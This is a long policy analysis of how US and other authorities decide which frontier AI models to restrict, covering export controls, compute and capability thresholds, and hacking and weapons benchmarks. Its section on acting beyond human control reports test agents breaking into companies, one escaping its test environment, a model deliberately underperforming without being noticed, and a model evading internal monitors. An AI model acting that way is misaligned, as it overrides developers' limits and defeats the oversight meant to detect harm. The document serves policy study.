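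It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not subject to export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

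The government could try to get round this with two arguments. The first is that if foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training their own models on its answers, then giving them access is close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy from the regulations. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but giving the same person the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. The second argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Fable's filters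 could not stop those answers, which depends again on the disputed jailbreak.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left little for a judge to decide.

Export control also affected people the government had no evident reason to exclude. Rozenshtein warned that it could bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model they were supposed to fix. The European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The label in the June order does not restrict access by nationality.

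### Did this amount to licensing?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in his White House, argued that its voluntary testing would turn out to be compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval for a model at or above the level of Mythos.

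Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though he accepts that no single step did. He says the president now determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. He also says OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

Each case has some features of a licence. The 12 June directive was literally a licence requirement, backed by penalties, but it applied to one company, covered only foreign access and came after the launch. With GPT-5.6, the government acted before the launch, as a licensing authority would, but it made a request, which OpenAI accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary.

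Two statements by officials connect the cases. During the Fable dispute, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. Kessler's reply is the strongest evidence for Ball and Conner's view, because the head of the bureau that enforces export controls told Congress on the record that a company that skipped the voluntary route might face compulsory measures.

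Conner's claim about standards fits the facts less well. A licensing system normally has criteria that an applicant can try to meet, and Ball complained that there were none. In June the administration seems to have had something closer to a veto, used case by case. The unpublished August framework may contain such criteria.

In the administration's defense, the White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission pointed to the order's disclaimer on mandatory licensing. But the disclaimer doesn't cover other laws, such as the one Commerce had used, so it doesn't protect a company that declines to take part.

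The delays were also short. Fable was restricted for 18 days and GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for 13, both less than the 30 days of access the order allows. This counts against the idea that the administration wanted to keep strong American models off the market. But a short delay doesn't make the process voluntary, which depends on whether a company could have refused to wait. The Fable case was more disruptive than its length suggests, since customers were already using the model when it became unavailable.

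The security argument is the strongest of the three replies. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process, roughly as several bills now before Congress would allow. But a good reason for restricting a model does not make the restriction voluntary. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Ball objects mostly to the lack of rules and the administration mostly defends the need to act.

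Some critics suspect that the directive was meant to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Hostility is unlikely to explain both interventions, since OpenAI, the target of the later one, had no such feud, but it may explain why Anthropic got a legal order and OpenAI got a request. Officials instead blame Anthropic's conduct. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the new order, and a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the problem. A source close to Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything and had received no details. These explanations are hard to tell apart because there are only two cases, and they differ in the company, its response and the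 stage of release.

### Later releases

The next launches should show whether the June interventions were an emergency measure or the start of a routine. Elon Musk announced the public release of Grok 4.5 in the same week that GPT-5.6 went on general sale, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). During the Fable dispute, the administration official said that other companies' models were not a national-security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If officials still applied that bar in July, Grok 4.5 may have fallen below it.

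It is unclear whether the companies submitted the more capable models that followed, OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, for government review before release. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot distinguish a quick review from no review. A company's own precautions do not settle the question either. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes how the company monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with software tools, which is separate from any government clearance. To know whether the June practice continued, outsiders would need the dates on which each company gave the government access, any designation by the NSA, and any request to delay or limit the launch.

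## Should the line be drawn by training compute, measured capability or company?

In the Fable 5 dispute, an administration official set the threshold at the level of a single model, Mythos. A lasting rule needs a threshold that companies can determine for themselves. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They could instead use a model's tested capabilities, how it compares with the best models at the time, or the size of the company that built it.

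California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has useful criteria for comparing these options. Officials who review its definitions must consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how complicated that is to decide, and whether anyone but the developer can check the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two other criteria are how easily a company can game the line and how well the line will still work as AI changes.

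### Compute thresholds in law

The usual American threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 executive order. When LawAI wrote *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models had used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> or fewer, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, pointed out that no research had found models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

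| Law or bill | Training compute | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or over 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None for the reporting duties | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Model is general-purpose, or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or hacking; people in the US can use it | Defunct Senate bill of December 2024 |
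| California's SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup>, including later training | Extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | Signed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force |

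The bill reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would also have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do with weapons and cyberattacks.

New York's legislature first passed a more elaborate rule. It covered models that exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments later replaced these tests with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law does not cover companies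 that only use or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one of the three to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's almost word for word.

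All three laws have two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. As under the Biden order, developers work out for themselves whether they are covered, and no official designates a model.

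### Estimating the compute for one model

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts with a short formula:

*C* = 6*ND*

*C* is the number of operations. *N* is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses on each piece of text; many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

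Suppose Larkfield's fictional model Heron has 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters and trains on 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens:

*C* = 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Heron's training compute is therefore nine times the European threshold and 10% below the American one. If Larkfield trained Heron on about 11% more text, it would reach the American threshold too, but its capabilities would probably change little.

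### What the formula leaves out

The estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that observers put this later stage at 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute and expected the share to grow. If the later stage made up 10% of Heron's training compute, the total would be exactly 10<sup>26</sup>. At 20%, the total would be 1.125 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Heron would be a frontier model under California law, which counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

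It is also unclear what else belongs in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether developers should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether they should count repeated work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. They also asked whether all customer use should count as training if a model keeps learning during that use. They worried that states would answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another. The shared wording in California, New York and Illinois has reduced that risk, but it doesn't settle how to count artificial data or failed runs.

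Distillation is a bigger gap. Suppose Larkfield trains a small model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, much of it text that Heron wrote. The formula gives 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds and excludes the compute used to train Heron. The small model may still have a good part of Heron's skill. New York's original clause might have covered it, depending on its cost. The current state laws add later training to the total only when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", and training a new model from scratch on another model's answers probably doesn't count as a modification.

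The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before replying, and it did better on many tasks when it had longer to think. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10<sup>26</sup> line. Answering can take far less compute than training. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so Heron would use 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to write a million tokens of reasoning about one software flaw. It could do this 45 million times before matching the compute used in its pretraining. Someone could also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, each far below the threshold.

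### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold can become too narrow and too broad at the same time. Better training methods produce capable models with less compute, so these models fall below it, while cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models above it. Sexton cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025 and projected 357 by 2030. Probably only a handful had passed 10<sup>26</sup> by mid-2025, but the projection for 2030 is 239.

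American export controls faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

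California has made its threshold fairly hard to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, so only the Legislature can change the definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, and *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists none as filed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law, argues that its value will depend partly on whether the state keeps the definition current.

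The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and guidance. It can't do much with the NSA's, which is classified.

Compute still does well on most of California's checklist. Developers can estimate it before training, and the calculation is simple apart from the disputed items. It is harder for outsiders to check. LawAI describes compute as easy to measure and verify, but that requires access to the company's records. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who had no such access, wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o1 and o3 had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They also expect companies to exploit the disputed items to stay just below a threshold, which would force regulators to audit training runs without making anyone safer.

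### Testing what the model can do

Executive Order 14409 relies on a capability test, which lets officials measure what they are worried about, or something close to it. A distilled model that is good at hacking scores well even if it took little compute to train, so the test doesn't become outdated when training methods improve.

Testers generally have to wait until a model exists, however, so a developer can't know at the planning stage whether its model will qualify. A capability rule can therefore control a model's release more easily than its development. Capability is also harder to measure consistently than training compute, because a model's test scores depend on how testers elicit its abilities.

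An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to define capability in terms of compute. It covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Someone would have had to decide which benchmarks counted and which 2024 model to use for comparison.

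Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation. First, if a company is regulated once it discovers that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to look. Second, they argue that officials need regulation partly to find out which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, so it makes little sense to require those answers before regulation applies.

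The first objection has less force when the government runs the tests, though under the June order a company can still decline to submit its model. The second has weakened for hacking since both objections were written in July 2025. Since Mythos, few officials have doubted that models can hack or that this matters. The second objection still applies to harder cases, such as whether a model would deceive its developer.

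A developer could game a capability test by training a model to do badly on the test's tasks, or by leaving out hacking data that it plans to add after the test. Keeping the tasks secret makes the first method harder, but it also means that developers can't predict the result and outsiders can't check it. The NSA's threshold therefore does badly on California's checklist, even if it measures the right thing.

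### Comparing a model with the best of its time

The EU's definition is essentially relative. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The White House framework of August 2026 reportedly also has a relative element, since it covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities.

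To apply a relative definition, officials have to measure the leading models as well as the one in question, and some of those may be unreleased. A developer can't be sure in advance where its model will rank, because that depends on what competitors release. Larkfield might start training Heron expecting it to lead the field, then find by launch day that three rivals are ahead. It could also delay a launch until a stronger rival's model is out, or keep its best model for internal use, which would make the public frontier look lower than it is.

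In return, nobody has to keep revising a number, though models that are still useful to an attacker drop out of the class.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a different moving line, based on how well regulators understand a model. Its precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats any chemical missing from an official list as new and forbids companies to make it without a licence. Similarly, a model would leave the frontier class once officials understood its abilities and risks. This seems more sensible for a security agency than a ranking, because an old model with unexplored abilities would stay in the class. But an official would have to decide when the government understood a model well enough, and would need test results to do so.

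### The European procedure, step by step

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold, a relative idea of the frontier and a decision by officials. It is the fullest public example of how a government can designate a model. If Larkfield planned to sell Heron in Europe, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Heron passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations about a ninth of the way through pretraining, and from then on the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities".
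2. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. Ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* gives the wording. Because Larkfield can do the sum in advance, the two weeks may start before training does.
3. With its notification, Larkfield may argue that Heron should not count as a systemic-risk model despite its compute. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and the Commission can reject them.
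4. If Larkfield fails to notify, the Commission can designate Heron anyway once it learns of the model. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. For this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the numbers of business users and other users.
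5. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, as *Article 52 Procedure* sets out.
6. Larkfield can ask for a reassessment of a designation after six months if it has new evidence.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, kept these steps. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still describes the two-week notice, the rebuttal and the six-month wait. Some of the supporting procedures were unfinished. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports on a 2026 draft regulation about how the Commission would evaluate general-purpose models and choose independent experts to help. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model against its provider's wishes.

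A European developer can read the criteria, argue its case and later ask to leave the class. Executive Order 14409 gives American developers none of these rights. The weak part of the European scheme is its compute threshold. The law is meant for the most advanced models, but by mid-2025 the threshold already covered at least 30, and many of those must since have fallen well behind. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. Until it does, a developer whose model is above the threshold but far from the frontier has to argue that the model doesn't belong in the class.

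### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a law that singles out developers. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on compute.

Proponents of drawing the line by company argue partly that new models appear every few weeks, while the companies at the frontier change slowly. They estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States, and lawmakers without technical training can follow which ones they are. A high threshold for company spending spares small companies and saves regulators' time. It would also have covered OpenAI's small reasoning models, whatever their training compute.

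They also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends on the other software and people involved. Two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone, for example if a capable agent without specialist knowledge of biology works with a weaker model that has it.

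Rules that apply to companies also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a duty that applies to each "new model" can lead to disputes about which changes qualify. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found across its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance and medicine. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve drugs one by one. A bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The Fable 5 episode supports the comparison with banks, because the government let the model back on sale after Anthropic changed the filters around it and made commitments about its own conduct.

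One objection is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies involved. The state laws support this answer because they count the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own.

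A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models from companies too small to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules might then be inadequate. They argue that the leading developers would still need special attention, and recommend heavy spending on defences for critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for the many risky systems behind the frontier. This is a serious gap for a security agency, because a small laboratory could distil a capable hacking model for a few million dollars, and that model could do harm despite the laboratory's small budget.

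Spending is also hard to measure. The sample rule counts research into models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". An accountant would have to decide which projects fit that description, and whether to include a data centre that serves customers by day and trains models at night. The state laws use revenue instead, which is easier to check but can miss a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money before it sells anything. Either threshold will also become outdated if the cost of AI research keeps rising, because more companies will pass $1 billion without getting any closer to the frontier.

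### A cheap filter, then a test

Many schemes combine these measures because a good test is expensive and requires skilled staff, secure computers and the developer's cooperation. A government therefore needs a quick way to choose which models to test, and compute and company size are suited to this. The 2024 Senate bill, for instance, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer above the threshold would then have run a government-designed evaluation comparing what people could do with and without the model, and officials would have had 90 days for any review of the results.

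Wrongly excluding a dangerous model from testing is worse than letting a harmless one through, because nobody examines the dangerous model, while the harmless one only takes up some of the testers' time. This favours a low threshold, with the test rather than the filter excluding most models, for as long as the laboratories can handle the numbers. A filter that passed 239 models would probably overwhelm them.

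It also matters whether a model must meet one condition or both, as the two versions of SB 1047 show. The early version covered models that met the compute threshold or matched the performance of those that did, so that it would catch efficient newcomers. The final version required both more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a training cost above $100 million, to exempt models that had become cheap to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the cost condition changed nothing at first, because any model that large already cost more than $100 million.

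For national-security testing, joining the criteria with "or", as the early version did, looks like the better choice. A filter could cover any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, any model from a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and any model distilled from one of these. It would have covered o1-mini because of its maker's spending. It would still miss an efficient model that a small company built without using anyone else's outputs, so officials would also need a power like the Commission's to designate models below the line.

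A rough filter such as training compute is more acceptable when mistakes have minor consequences. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If California's definition wrongly covers a model, the developer has to publish some extra documents. If a designation could delay a launch, a mistake would do far more harm, and a compute threshold alone would be hard to justify.

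The filter must also alert officials early enough for them to test a model before release. Laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. The June order does not require a developer to tell the NSA that a model exists. Of the schemes now in force, only the European one requires notice that may arrive while the model is still in training.

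## Which capabilities would trigger the label?

Officials who designate models by testing them must choose which abilities to test. Executive Order 14409 lists only "advanced cyber capabilities". Other laws and AI companies' safety policies also cover help with biological and chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological knowledge, autonomous action beyond human control, and the automation of AI research.

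### Finding and exploiting software flaws

A cyberattack usually requires finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. A model that does both cheaply lets more people break into hospitals, banks and power companies. Flaws unknown to the software's makers, called zero-days, are especially dangerous because no fix exists.

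*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The researchers also gave Mythos a set of Firefox flaws that Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos turned them into working exploits 181 times, whereas Opus had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to work overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

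Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to do this. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other companies' general-purpose models will probably gain it too, even if their makers don't intend it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran a newer version of Mythos through two simulated attacks on company networks. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model completed the first, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. An older version of Mythos had looked almost equal to GPT-5.5, with three successes to two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In both simulations the attacker started inside a small, undefended network, so the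 results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-guarded targets.

Researchers disagree about how much of an advance Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit-writing, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos found just one more vulnerability, of low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic's own researchers were most concerned about the model's ability to build complete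 attacks out of the flaws it found (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). A cyber threshold should therefore probably give more weight to exploit-writing than to finding flaws.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders, produced evidence from real software. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos flagged 6,202 such flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reported a wider gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among findings that both Claude and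 the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Mythos evidently found many real flaws, but the headline counts overstate their severity.

Press comparisons of Mythos with its rivals often relied on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to make the affected program crash. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports 83.8% for Mythos 5 and notes that OpenAI had released its model without political trouble while Mythos 5 was under export controls.

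The similar scores do not show that the models were equally dangerous. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as its imperfect tasks allow. Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it. On ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, although their CyberGym scores differ by less than four points.

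Later models have gone well beyond these results. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber risk that GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen short of. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
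- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which security experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke through a widely used browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra defeated the official version after another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

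An outside laboratory, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's setup, with web access and up to 64 AI assistants working under the main one, may also have brought out more of what Astra can do. A government that copied OpenAI's wording would have to define "many" and "hardened" before applying it.

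### Biological and chemical weapons

A model could help someone make or spread a disease or a toxic chemical. The damage could be far greater than from most cyberattacks, and harder to reverse. Policies usually set two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and the higher one if it helps an expert create something new and more dangerous or does all the work without people.

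OpenAI puts Astra at the lower level, which it calls High. On 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, Astra scored 56%, while human virologists averaged 22%. It scored 41% on open-ended questions about published laboratory procedures, below the 54% needed to rank in roughly the top fifth of the scientists who took the test. Astra did not reach OpenAI's provisional threshold on any of the four tests for the higher level.

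A model that answers test questions well may not help people succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI describes the High rating as precautionary and says studies of people doing real laboratory work could change it. Successive models have also improved less clearly in biology than in hacking. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra before release. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on one virology test but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology benchmark.

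### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model can't supply. A model might still save a state weapons programme time or help it avoid mistakes. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is easier to make but would usually kill far fewer people. A model could trigger the label if it gives people outside an established weapons programme useful information that they could not get from public sources.

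There is almost no public evidence on whether any model can help design nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated Astra in three categories, none of them nuclear. American law also keeps most information about nuclear weapon design secret, so testers can't publish their questions or explain why an answer was right. A classified test may be the only workable kind for this ability, though secrecy is hard to justify for some others.

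### Acting beyond human control

A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. It might break into another company's systems while pursuing an ordinary goal, hide what it is doing from the people supervising it, or resist their attempts to stop it. The label could apply to models that can escape a secure environment, or avoid monitoring long enough to do serious damage.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed the same month that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters).

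OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and built a new test from the benchmark's hardest tasks, with tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, but OpenAI warns that avoiding failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

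The breaches support adding loss of control to the trigger, because a hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system, not whether it will do so uninvited. They also happened during the developers' own testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent them. However, the models were doing exercises that called for hacking, and the public accounts do not show that escaping human control was their goal. Poorly isolated test environments may explain much of what happened.

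It would also be hard to set a threshold for overstepping. Testers can measure an ability such as cyber skill by setting harder tasks, but overstepping is partly a tendency and may appear only in rare circumstances. Testers can still measure some of the relevant abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests without being noticed, the model succeeded, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

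### Automating AI research

A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the arrival of all the other dangerous abilities. Officials would have less time to test each generation of models, and one company or country could gain a long lead. The harm is indirect, since improving a training program does not itself hurt anyone. Officials could define the trigger as a model that does the work of a whole research team, or that makes AI progress much faster than before.

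OpenAI judged that Astra fell below its High level for self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's provisional threshold. A government would find it difficult to test this ability independently, because the most realistic tasks and the information about how much research has sped up both come from inside the companies.

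### Why the American order covers only cyber

Earlier and foreign schemes use longer lists.

| Capability | Executive Order 14409 | Biden's order of 2023 | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
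| Loss of human control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No | Not as a risk of its own |

Only the 2026 order directly uses its list as a test that a model passes or fails. In California, for instance, coverage depends on training compute, and the list describes the risks that large developers must plan for.

The order does not explain why it covers only cyber capabilities. It may be because officials began work on it in response to Mythos, whose most alarming ability was hacking, and perhaps also because they gave the job to the NSA and CISA, which know how to judge an attack on a computer network. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, meaning giving models human values, towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

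The order's main remedy, early access, also suits cyber better than the other capabilities. If a bank or a software company gets a powerful model a month before everyone else, it can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Early access to a model that is good at biology would not give hospitals a comparable way to protect patients from a new disease. Designation could still help with biology by prompting stronger safeguards or closer study, but the order does not require either.

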